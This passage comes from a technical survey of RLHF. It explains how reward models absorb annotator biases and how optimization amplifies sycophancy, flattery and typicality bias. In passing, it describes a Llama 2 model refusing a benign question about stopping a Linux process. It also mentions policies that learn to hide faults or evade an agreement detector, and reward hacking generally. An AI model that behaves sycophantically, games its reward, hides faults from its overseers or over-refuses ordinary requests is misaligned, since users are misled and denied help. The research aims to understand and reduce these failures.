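Reward hacking happens when a policy finds responses that the reward model scores highly but annotators would not like. It comes from errors in the learned reward, usually on responses unlike those in the comparisons. The difference in choice rules would remain even without those errors. Xiao and colleagues show that a KL-regularized policy still departs from the annotators' shares when the reward model represents their preferences perfectly. However, the two problems can aggravate each other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy, because strong optimization can shift a lot of probability in response to a small reward gap.

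Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, use "objective mismatch" for a broader problem. Engineers use separate measures to train the reward model, train the policy and evaluate the finished system, and they tend to assume that progress on one brings progress on the others. One example in the paper is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Lambert and Calandra think DPO reduces the problem by tying the reward and the policy together. But DPO doesn't address the difference in rationality, because it leaves both the annotators' choice rule and the policy's choice rule unchanged.

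### The argument for sharpening

Milli and colleagues give the clearest formal case for a system that chooses more reliably than the people it learns from. In their model, a person who knows the true reward gives a robot noisily rational orders. An obedient robot carries out each order and so repeats the person's mistakes. A second robot estimates the reward from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate. If its prior and its model of the person are correct, the second robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one, since obeying is always among its options. The noisier the person, the larger its eventual advantage over the obedient one, although it also learns more slowly.

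The advantage can reverse when the model is wrong. In simulations, a robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about could do worse than an obedient one. Milli and colleagues suggest testing for this with an initial period of obedience. A robot with the right features should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, so frequent disagreement is a sign that features are missing.

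Applied to RLHF, the argument is that the annotators' picks reveal what they value, that their inconsistency is only error, and that a policy can therefore serve them better by leaving the inconsistency out. It needs four premises:

1. Slips are independent of content. Annotators don't err systematically in favor of particular kinds of response, as most people do in the Linda problem.
2. People share one utility. When two annotators disagree, at least one of them has made a mistake, which is hard to believe of political questions.
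3. What annotators judge is what the policy optimizes. This is already doubtful in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, where people judged short clips and the optimizer added up rewards over much longer stretches.
4. The annotators' choice rule stays fixed as the policy changes. A policy that learns to hide its faults would break this premise, because people would then make more mistakes about its responses than they made about the old ones.

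For a single pair, the premise about slips is stronger than necessary. Even if annotators err more often on some kinds of content than on others, the majority will still pick the better response as long as each annotator errs less than half the time. But a reward model is also used to weigh gains on some prompts against losses on others, as with the habit that wins 99% of the time on one prompt in five. Any difference in error rates then becomes a difference in estimated value, and a policy with a small τ will act on it very consistently.

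## Treating systematic errors as random noise

The argument for sharpening assumes that annotators' errors don't depend on content. If annotators share a bias, the reward model learns it along with the reward, and we can't detect it from the comparisons alone.

### How the fit absorbs a bias

Suppose annotators care about the true reward $r$ but also respond to a feature $f$ that has nothing to do with it, such as how much a response flatters the user. If the feature has weight $b$, they choose according to

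$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(x,A) - u(x,B)]\big), \qquad u(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,f(x,y).$$

An engineer who doesn't know about the bias fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which matches each pair's predicted win rate to the actual one. Only a reward gap of $u(x,A) - u(x,B)$ does this. With enough comparisons and a flexible enough network, the fitted reward is therefore

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) + b\,f(x,y) + k(x),$$

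where $k(x)$ is the harmless constant that comparisons never determine. The fit recovers reward plus bias exactly.

For example, let β = 1, and suppose A is better than B by 0.5, but B flatters the user and gains 1.6 from the bias. B then leads by 1.1 and wins 75% of the votes. The reward model scores B 1.1 higher and correctly predicts that B will win 75% of future votes, so a test on new comparisons does not reveal the error. More data reduces the standard error of the gap from about 0.07 after 1,000 votes to 0.007 after 100,000, but does not remove the bias.

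The fitted reward absorbs small biases in the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers biases that come from a rater's state, which raters may share if they work under similar conditions. In its example, shifting a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.53 adds 0.12 to the fitted reward gap. The paper notes that neural networks often tolerate substantial random label noise, but standard training does not remove errors that consistently favor one kind of response.

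Knowing which annotator made each choice helps only partly. BARP, which Ferrara and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow for evaluator bias, and *BA-DPO* (2026) discusses it as background to a bias-adjusted form of DPO. Suppose each annotator $k$ gives flattery $f$ a separate weight $b_k$. We can then estimate from the comparisons how much the weights differ. But adding the same amount $a$ to every $b_k$ and subtracting $a f$ from the reward leaves every choice probability unchanged. If one annotator's weight is 1.6 and another's is 0.6, we can infer the difference of 1.0, but not whether the second annotator is slightly biased toward flattery, unbiased or averse to it. Assuming that the biases average zero would determine the weights, but that assumption is doubtful when annotators may share a bias.

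Researchers can also compare a reward model with fresh human judgments. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this for reward models and for language models acting as judges. The models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. Their preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, and in more than half of those involving vagueness or jargon. The paper links these preferences to imbalances between the responses humans chose and rejected in the training data of widely used reward models. This is evidence that reward models pick up and exaggerate patterns in their data. But because the test used the human majority as its standard, it can't detect a bias that the majority shares.

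### Goals and errors that produce the same behavior

The annotators may simply like flattery, in which case $b f$ is part of what they value and the fit is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behavior is enough to distinguish preferences from errors without further assumptions.

They divide a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into behavior. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the person's complete behavior $\pi$, including what they would do in situations that never arise, looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and outputs $\pi$. Three extreme pairs are especially simple:

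| Planner | Reward | What this implies about an annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere | Has no preferences and picks by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for all others | Wants exactly what they pick and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for all others | Dislikes everything they pick and always errs |

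Hardly anyone would believe the first or third description, and a natural way to rule them out is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Running a planner on its reward gives $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. Each pair in the table is $\pi$ with a little code added, so all three are close to the minimum length.

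A sensible description of a person needs much more detail, such as how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what the person will pay and why that influence seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favor the three extreme pairs over the sensible one. It also can't distinguish the sensible pair from its mirror image, in which the person has the opposite reward and acts against it, because the mirror image adds only two minus signs.

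Part of this argument is not proven. Program length depends on the programming language, and in some contrived languages the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann give only qualitative reasons for thinking that the sensible pair is complex, and they label that claim a conjecture. The claim about the mirror image is firmer, since it needs only a language in which negation adds little to a program's length.

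Science faces this problem all the time, but there it matters less. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, points out that two physical theories with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. When two reward functions predict the same human behavior, the choice between them still matters, because an optimizer will produce flattery under one and avoid it under the other.

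A better reply is that people judge one another's goals and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behavior alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions determine what counts as a mistake. How a person reached a choice may also provide evidence. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and think her cards are better than Bob's, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his are better. She makes the same call either way, but seeing how she estimated her chances could reveal which goal she had, provided the observer knew what the parts of her reasoning meant.

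The Bradley–Terry model also makes a normative assumption. It treats what annotators prefer on average as what they value, and only their inconsistency as error. This makes it a noisy version of the second row of the table.

### Learning the bias from data

If the planner is unknown, a program could try to learn it together with the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested two versions of this approach, both of which assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first also used tasks with known rewards, so that the program could learn the planner before inferring any rewards. The second assumed that the person was close to optimal, so it trained a neural network to plan well, then adjusted that planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behavior.

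The tests used simulated people in mazes on a 14-by-14 grid. Some discounted the future inconsistently, some looked only a few steps ahead, and others were too confident or not confident enough about where their moves would take them. There was also an optimal planner, and each of the six had a noisy version. Shah and colleagues planned with each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward this collected:

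| Treatment of the planner | Average share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a near-optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned from scratch | 2.6% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Learning from scratch predicted behavior unusually well. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions in rearranged mazes, compared with 64% for the version that started from a near-optimal planner. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless, so better prediction did not indicate a better reward. Similarly, testing a biased reward model on new comparisons does not reveal its bias.

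Shah and colleagues were cautious even about the better results, because a neural network plans imprecisely. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward, while a network that had learned from known rewards recovered 86.9%. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias, but their figures are more mixed. The exact planner, which assumed optimality, beat that network for all six demonstrators without noise. It did worse for five of the six noisy demonstrators, and recovered under 9% of the reward for two of them. Learning the planner was therefore a poor substitute for exact planning when demonstrators made only systematic errors, but much safer when they also made random ones.

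### When a bias is known

In the flattery example, an engineer who knew $b$ and $f$ could subtract $b f$ from the fitted reward to recover $r$. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a known bias can even make a person easier to learn from than someone who always acts optimally.

They simulated biases by altering the standard equation for planning ahead, the Bellman equation:

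$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The value of a state, $V(s)$, is what the best action is worth, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the state that follows. $P$ gives the chance of each next state, and the discount $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. Each part of the equation can go wrong:

| Part of the equation | Simulated bias |
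|---|---|
| Taking the best action | Boltzmann noise |
| Chances of each next state | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | Giving losses a different weight from gains, with less sensitivity to large amounts |
| Adding up rewards | Caring mainly about the most intense moment |
| Weight of the future | Discounting too heavily; planning only a few steps ahead; hyperbolic discounting |

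In the first experiment, a program that was given each simulated person's exact bias watched that person act in small, randomly generated environments, then calculated a probability for each of 64 possible reward functions. Every bias except the one involving losses and gains had some setting at which the program did better than with an optimal person. It did best with strongly optimistic people, followed by people who thought events were more random than they were.

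This is because many different rewards can lead to the same optimal behavior, like that of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' nearly perfect viewer. Errors that depend on the rewards, including systematic ones, contain information about them.

In one driving simulation, for example, a program tried to infer which of four reward functions a driver had, and the driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The 7-step driver merged into the same gap under all four, so the program learned almost nothing. The 3-step driver sometimes went off the road to overtake, but only when its reward function gave enough weight to speed, so its behavior gave about as much information as ruling out two of the four.

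The benefit can disappear if the program has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues repeated the inference assuming Boltzmann choice with β = 10, the results were sometimes worse than ignoring the behavior and keeping the prior. Suppose a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is beyond their planning horizon. A program that assumes Boltzmann choice infers that the two rewards are similar in value. In many cases, though, a rough model of the bias was enough. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann choice, as did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another.

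The Boltzmann model may do less harm than these results suggest, because Chan and colleagues fixed β at a fairly high value and used a score that severely penalizes confident mistakes. Fitting β would probably have made the program less confident. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, fitting β removed most of the regret for a person with two combined biases. It wouldn't help with the flattery example, because the two responses rank the same way for any positive β.

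### How much error a small mistake can cause

No model of annotators will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give two answers. They represent a reward by its parameters $\theta$ and measure the error in the human model by KL divergence.

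Their first result shows that when actions are continuous, a nearly correct model of human behavior can still lead to badly wrong inferences. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a true pattern of behavior that is as close as desired to the model, for every reward and in every state, but for which the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible. This holds even though the dataset contains only the actions that the person was most likely to take.

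The proof chooses a true behavior that makes the observed data misleading. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines which end they prefer. A single pick of 1 suggests that $\theta$ is near 1. But this person may prefer the low end and also be unusually likely to pick numbers in a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that their overall behavior hardly differs from the model, yet the inference is completely wrong. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. The construction also doesn't carry over directly to comparisons, because a choice between two options has no tiny intervals where a large error would barely change overall behavior.

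The second result gives a guarantee if the choice model is strongly log-concave. This means that as the parameters move away from their best-fitting values, the log-likelihood falls at least as fast as a parabola with curvature $c$. With unlimited data, the argument is short. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the average log-probability that the assumed model $\tilde\pi_\theta$ gives to the person's choices, let $\hat\theta$ be the fitted parameters, and let $\pi^*$ be the person's actual behavior under the true parameters $\theta^*$. Then

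$$\frac{c}{2}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \ell(\hat\theta) - \ell(\theta^*) \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \tilde\pi_{\theta^*}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \tilde\pi_{\hat\theta}) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \tilde\pi_{\theta^*}).$$

The squared error in the parameters is therefore at most $2/c$ times the error in the human model. This version requires log-concavity only for the assumed model, while Hong and colleagues also assume it for the person's true behavior.

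Log-concavity rules out some ordinary situations, such as an action becoming less attractive as a parameter rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3-by-3 grid, where going up is the best move when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Even when the condition holds, $c$ can be very small. For a single comparison with β = 1, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted win rate, so it is about 0.19 at 75% and 0.01 at 99%. Shifting the win rate from 50% to 53% gives a divergence of 0.0018 and changes the reward gap by 0.12. Shifting it from 99% to 99.9% gives a divergence only about four times as large but changes the gap by 2.3.

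The bound is also loose for some biases. Hong and colleagues derive a bound on the divergence that results when a person discounts the future differently from the model. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the bound is 500, far too high to be reassuring.

Their experiments gave better results than this limit suggests. In three gridworlds, the task was to infer how much simulated people valued reaching a goal. These people either underestimated the chance that a move would go astray or discounted the future too heavily. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the task was to infer the location of the landing pad from players who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning. In both settings, the reward error rose with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

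Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and used it as a model of the true human behavior. As the assumed model moved step by step from near-optimal play toward this imitation, the inferred location of the landing pad became more accurate.

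This result is encouraging, but the test was easy. The final model was the same program that simulated human behavior, so inference was almost certain to succeed there. The intermediate models mixed near-optimal play with that program, whereas a researcher improving a model of human behavior might correct one bias and miss another. The reward also had only one unknown number.

### When the wrong model still gives a usable reward

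Some uses of a reward tolerate more error than others. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors are harmless under two standards. The weaker one requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward. The stronger one requires it to rank all policies in the same order. Assuming Boltzmann choice and unlimited data gives the following results:

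| How the person really differs from the model | Same best policies? | Same ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Only β is different | Yes | Yes |
| Another choice rule, but the best action is always the most common | Yes | Not in general |
| A worse action is sometimes the most common | Not in general | Not in general |
| Different discount, or different beliefs about what actions do | Not in general | Not in general |

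By comparison, a model that assumes perfectly optimal behavior tolerates no error at all under either standard.

The second and third rows show mild and severe flattery bias for a single prompt. If A is better by 0.5 and flattery adds 0.3 to B, A still wins 55% of the votes and a pure maximizer still chooses it. If flattery adds 1.6, the maximizer chooses B. Even the mild bias affects a KL-regularized policy, because that policy depends on the size of the gap, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2.

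The last row is more surprising, since a discount of 0.98 seems almost the same as 0.97. But some changes to a reward leave behavior unaffected at one discount and not at another. For example, we can assign each state $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole path these terms nearly all cancel, so a person with discount $\gamma$ ranks policies as before. At another discount $\gamma'$ they no longer cancel, leaving an extra $(\gamma - \gamma')\,\Phi(s')$ for each move. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state and the discounts differ by 0.01, entering that state seems to earn an extra 10. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that even a tiny difference in discount can produce a reward nearly unrelated to the true one. This is a worst case over all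 possible rewards, and they note that prior knowledge about the reward might exclude such cases. The usual setup for chatbots avoids this problem by treating a complete response as a single choice.

Skalse and Abate appear to contradict Hong and colleagues' optimism. They prove that for any continuous choice model, including Boltzmann choice, an arbitrarily small change in behavior can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. The results seem to conflict because the two papers measure error differently. Suppose the true reward gap between A and B is 0.001, so that A is chosen 50.025% of the time with β = 1. A bias that lowers this to 49.975% changes the inferred gap to −0.001. This error is negligible by Hong and colleagues' measure, but Skalse and Abate ignore the scale of the reward and compare how it ranks policies, so by their measure the error is as large as possible.

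If β really is 1, Hong and colleagues' measure seems more useful here, because the wrong response is only 0.001 worse. But comparisons don't reveal β, so the vote could also be almost even when one response is much worse, and the same tiny bias would then make a maximizer choose it.

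## How optimization enlarges a bias in the comparisons

A reward model that has learned its annotators' bias scores some responses too high. Users see only the policy's responses, so the bias's effect on them depends on how far optimization moves the policy toward the overrated ones. The best-studied example is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. For instance, a user might ask whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and add that they think it does. A sycophantic response agrees, while a corrective one explains that muscle can't become fat.

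Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia use this example in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where they work out when optimization makes sycophancy more common. Their theorems assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches the exact optimum of its objective. They also measure reward gaps in real reward models.

### Predicting the change from the reference policy

Let $g(x,y)$ be any measure of a response's behavior, such as 1 if it agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The optimal KL-regularized policy weights each reference probability by $w = e^{r/\tau}$, so the average of $g$ under the new policy is $\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g\,w]/\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]$, and subtracting the old average gives

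$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}.$$

The covariance is positive when responses with the behavior tend to have higher weights than the rest. Everything on the right-hand side of the equation comes from the reference policy and the reward model, so an engineer could in principle estimate the change before optimizing.

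For a yes-or-no behavior, let $p$ be the share of reference responses that agree, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average weights of the agreeing and the correcting responses. The change is then

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Put another way, optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$. If annotators pick the agreeing response in 55% of comparisons, every agreeing response scores about 0.2 higher (with β = 1). At τ = 0.1 that small majority multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, about 7.4, and at τ = 0.01 by $e^{20}$, about 485 million:

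| Agreement before optimization | After, τ = 0.1 | After, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 20% | 65% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 7% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 7 in a million | 99.8% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that when the reference model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, the factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, which practically eliminates the effect. The bottom row of the table supports this at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.01, where the weight is large enough to overcome odds of a million to one. At the exact optimum, only a response that the reference policy never gives is safe at every τ. A real training run is less dangerous in this respect, because it can only reinforce responses it samples, and it would probably never sample a one-in-a-million response.

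### Weak and strong optimization

When τ is large compared with the differences in reward, the weight $e^{r/\tau}$ is close to $1 + r/\tau$. The change in agreement is then approximately

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\tau}\,\big(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0\big),$$

where $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards of the agreeing and the correcting responses. Under weak optimization, agreement therefore rises if agreeing responses score higher on average. This mean-gap condition is easy to check, but it says little about strong optimization, because the exponential gives more and more of the weight to the few highest-scoring responses.

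In one of the paper's counterexamples, every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of the correcting responses score 0 and the other 1% score 3. If the reference policy agrees half the time, lowering τ first raises agreement, to a peak of 71% near τ = 0.8. Lowering τ further shifts probability to the rare corrections that score 3, and agreement drops to 60% at τ = 0.5, 11% at τ = 0.3 and almost nothing at τ = 0.1. If the scores of the agreeing and correcting responses are swapped, agreement first falls to 29% and then climbs to nearly 100%. In that case, an engineer who tried a large τ first, as a precaution, would wrongly conclude that optimization reduces sycophancy.

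Optimization doesn't have to involve training. In best-of-N sampling, the reference policy writes N candidate responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Let $U(y)$ be the chance that a fresh reference response scores no higher than $y$. A candidate wins if the other $N-1$ all score lower, which has probability $U^{N-1}$, and any of the N candidates can be the winner. Sampling this way therefore multiplies the reference probability of $y$ by $N U^{N-1}$, and by the same steps as before,

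$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best of }N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big).$$

This formula assumes that no two candidates tie, but it describes what the system actually does, whereas the first formula describes an ideal optimum. It depends only on how the reward model ranks responses, so neither β nor the scale of the reward matters. If every agreeing response outscores every correcting one and the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, agreement rises to 59% with four candidates and 97% with sixteen. But selection can never multiply a response's probability by more than N, so sixteen candidates raise a one-in-a-million chance to at most sixteen in a million. A confident reference model is therefore much better protected here than under a KL penalty with a small τ.

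### From votes to a reward gap

Only some comparisons can create the gap between $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$, namely those between an agreeing response $y_1$ and a correcting response $y_0$. Shapira and colleagues summarize the annotators' bias on a prompt by the average log-odds in these mixed pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right].$$

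If the Bradley–Terry model is right, each log-odds is the difference between two rewards, so $B(x)$ equals the mean reward gap. For other link functions, the inverse link replaces the log-odds.

$B$ can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. If nine in ten of them beat any correction in 60% of comparisons, and the tenth, perhaps a badly written one, wins only 1%, agreeing responses win 54% of mixed comparisons. Yet $B$ is about −0.09, because the one response that loses heavily outweighs the nine that win narrowly. By the mean-gap condition, weak optimization should then reduce agreement. It does so only when τ is above about 10, and by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At lower τ, agreement rises from 50% to 57% at τ = 1 and 98% at τ = 0.1. Slocum and colleagues' typical range for τ was 0.01 to 0.1, so engineers would do better to compare $m_1$ with $m_0$ at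 the τ they plan to use.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and then even the sign of $B$ can mislead. The paper gives an example with two agreeing and two correcting responses whose preferences run in a circle. The second agreeing response usually beats one correction, which usually beats the other correction, which in turn usually beats the agreeing response. $B$ is 0.32 in this example, but the best-fitting rewards are 0.07 lower on average for agreement. To limit such surprises, Shapira and colleagues prove that

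$$\bar r_1 - \bar r_0 \;\ge\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the model's average error in predicting mixed win rates, and all of these win rates, real and predicted, lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an error of two percentage points and win rates between 10% and 90%, the correction is 0.22. If some pairs are as lopsided as 99 to 1, it grows to 2.0, which is more than most biases.

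Annotators may favor agreement because they find it more supportive or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the second cause is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses. If they are right, using a separate judge would help.

### Reward gaps in real reward models

The experiments used three public reward models trained on human comparisons: DeBERTa-v3 (about 0.4 billion parameters), an OpenLLaMA model (3 billion) and Beaver (7 billion). The prompts came from the question-answering part of SycophancyEval, which builds on factual benchmarks such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges an answer the model has already given and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses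 when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate.

The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. These reward models favored correction on most prompts, so weak optimization against them should reduce sycophancy on those prompts.

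Part of the gap may come from style. A model told to support the user probably sounds warmer and more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone. Some of the prompts also contain no real mistake, such as one that asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue.

They then split the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to responses from a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others, as predicted. This is a fairly easy test, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the responses, but it shows that a gap measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. A version of the Llama model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the version before PPO. Although most prompts favor correction,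 large increases in sycophancy on a minority of prompts could outweigh small decreases on the rest and raise the average. With only one pair of models, it is hard to know whether this explains the increase.

### The agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops optimization from increasing agreement. They require the policy to agree with a false belief no more often than the reference policy does. Among the policies that meet this condition, they pick the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF optimum. Ordinary RLHF produces exactly this policy if the reward of each agreeing response is lower by

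$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \tau \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

Optimization multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and subtracting $\lambda$ from the rewards cancels this by dividing the odds by the same number. The relative odds within each group stay the same, so the policy still learns which corrections are better than others. In the example with a 55% vote, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and agreement stays at its original level.

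Staying at the original level may not be enough. In the earlier flattery example, a bias of 1.6 put the flattering response ahead by 1.1. The penalty would only cancel that lead, so a reference policy that flatters 20% of the time would still do so. Subtracting the whole bias of 1.6 would cut flattery to about 0.2% at τ = 0.1. However, the penalty requires less information, because $m_1$ and $m_0$ can be estimated without knowing what the annotators truly value.

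The minimal penalty requires someone to know which prompts contain a false belief, since penalizing agreement everywhere would discourage the model from telling users that they are right. It also requires a detector for agreement, and a policy under strong optimization may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Calculating $\lambda$ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest one shared value that holds agreement steady on average, though they did not train a model with it. In 2024 Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman had already reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar agreement signal. It is not yet known whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than cruder penalties do.

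The covariance identity also holds when $g$ measures something other than agreement, such as length or tone. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, for instance, proposes checking public models for unusually quick and strong emotional validation, in case annotators working under stress have rewarded it. So far the audit is only a plan, and the paper reports no measurements.

### A preference for typical text

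Annotators may also favor text simply because it is familiar. Psychologists have long found that people like things more after seeing them often, and that they more readily believe what is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting error typicality bias and argue that it makes language models repetitive. They measure how typical a response is by the probability that a base model, trained only to predict text, gives it. If α is the strength of the bias, the learned reward is

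$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt and therefore cancels. Since $e^{(\alpha/\tau)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\alpha/\tau}$, putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{r_{\text{true}}/\tau}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha/\tau} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\tau}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}/\tau}.$$

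With α = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the exponent is 6. If two jokes are equally good and the reference policy tells the first twice as often as the second, the optimized policy tells it $2^6 = 64$ times as often. For five equally good jokes the effect looks like this:

| | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 | Joke 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
| Optimized, α = 0 | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% |
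| Optimized, α = 0.5, τ = 0.1 | 69% | 23% | 6% | 1% | 0.1% |

The middle row shows how this mechanism differs from ordinary sharpening, which exaggerates differences in votes. When unbiased annotators are evenly split, the reward gap is zero, so the exact optimum leaves the jokes in their original proportions, however small τ is. Typicality bias breaks the tie in favor of the jokes the model already produced most often.

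The formula assumes that the same model measures typicality and serves as the reference policy. In RLHF the reference policy has usually had further training, so optimization leaves its odds unchanged and raises only the base model's odds to the power α/τ. If the reference policy produces two jokes equally often but the base model is twice as likely to produce the first, the optimized policy would produce the first 32 times as often as the second.

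To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the response with the higher probability under a base model also had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. According to the appendix to the conference version of *Verbalized Sampling*, moving from one standard deviation less typical to one standard deviation more typical raised a response's chance of winning by 17 to 19 percentage points. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

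These values are in different units from the 0.5 in the joke example, though the numbers are close. The regression used the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For responses of $T$ tokens, the exponent that matches the regression is $1 + \alpha/(T\tau)$. With α = 0.57, τ = 0.1 and 100 tokens, the exponent is 1.06 instead of 6.7, so odds of 2 to 1 become 2.1 to 1 instead of 104 to 1. At τ = 0.01 they become about 3 to 1. The direction of the effect is the same, but the estimate doesn't support an exponent of 6 or more except perhaps for answers of about one word, and most HelpSteer responses were longer.

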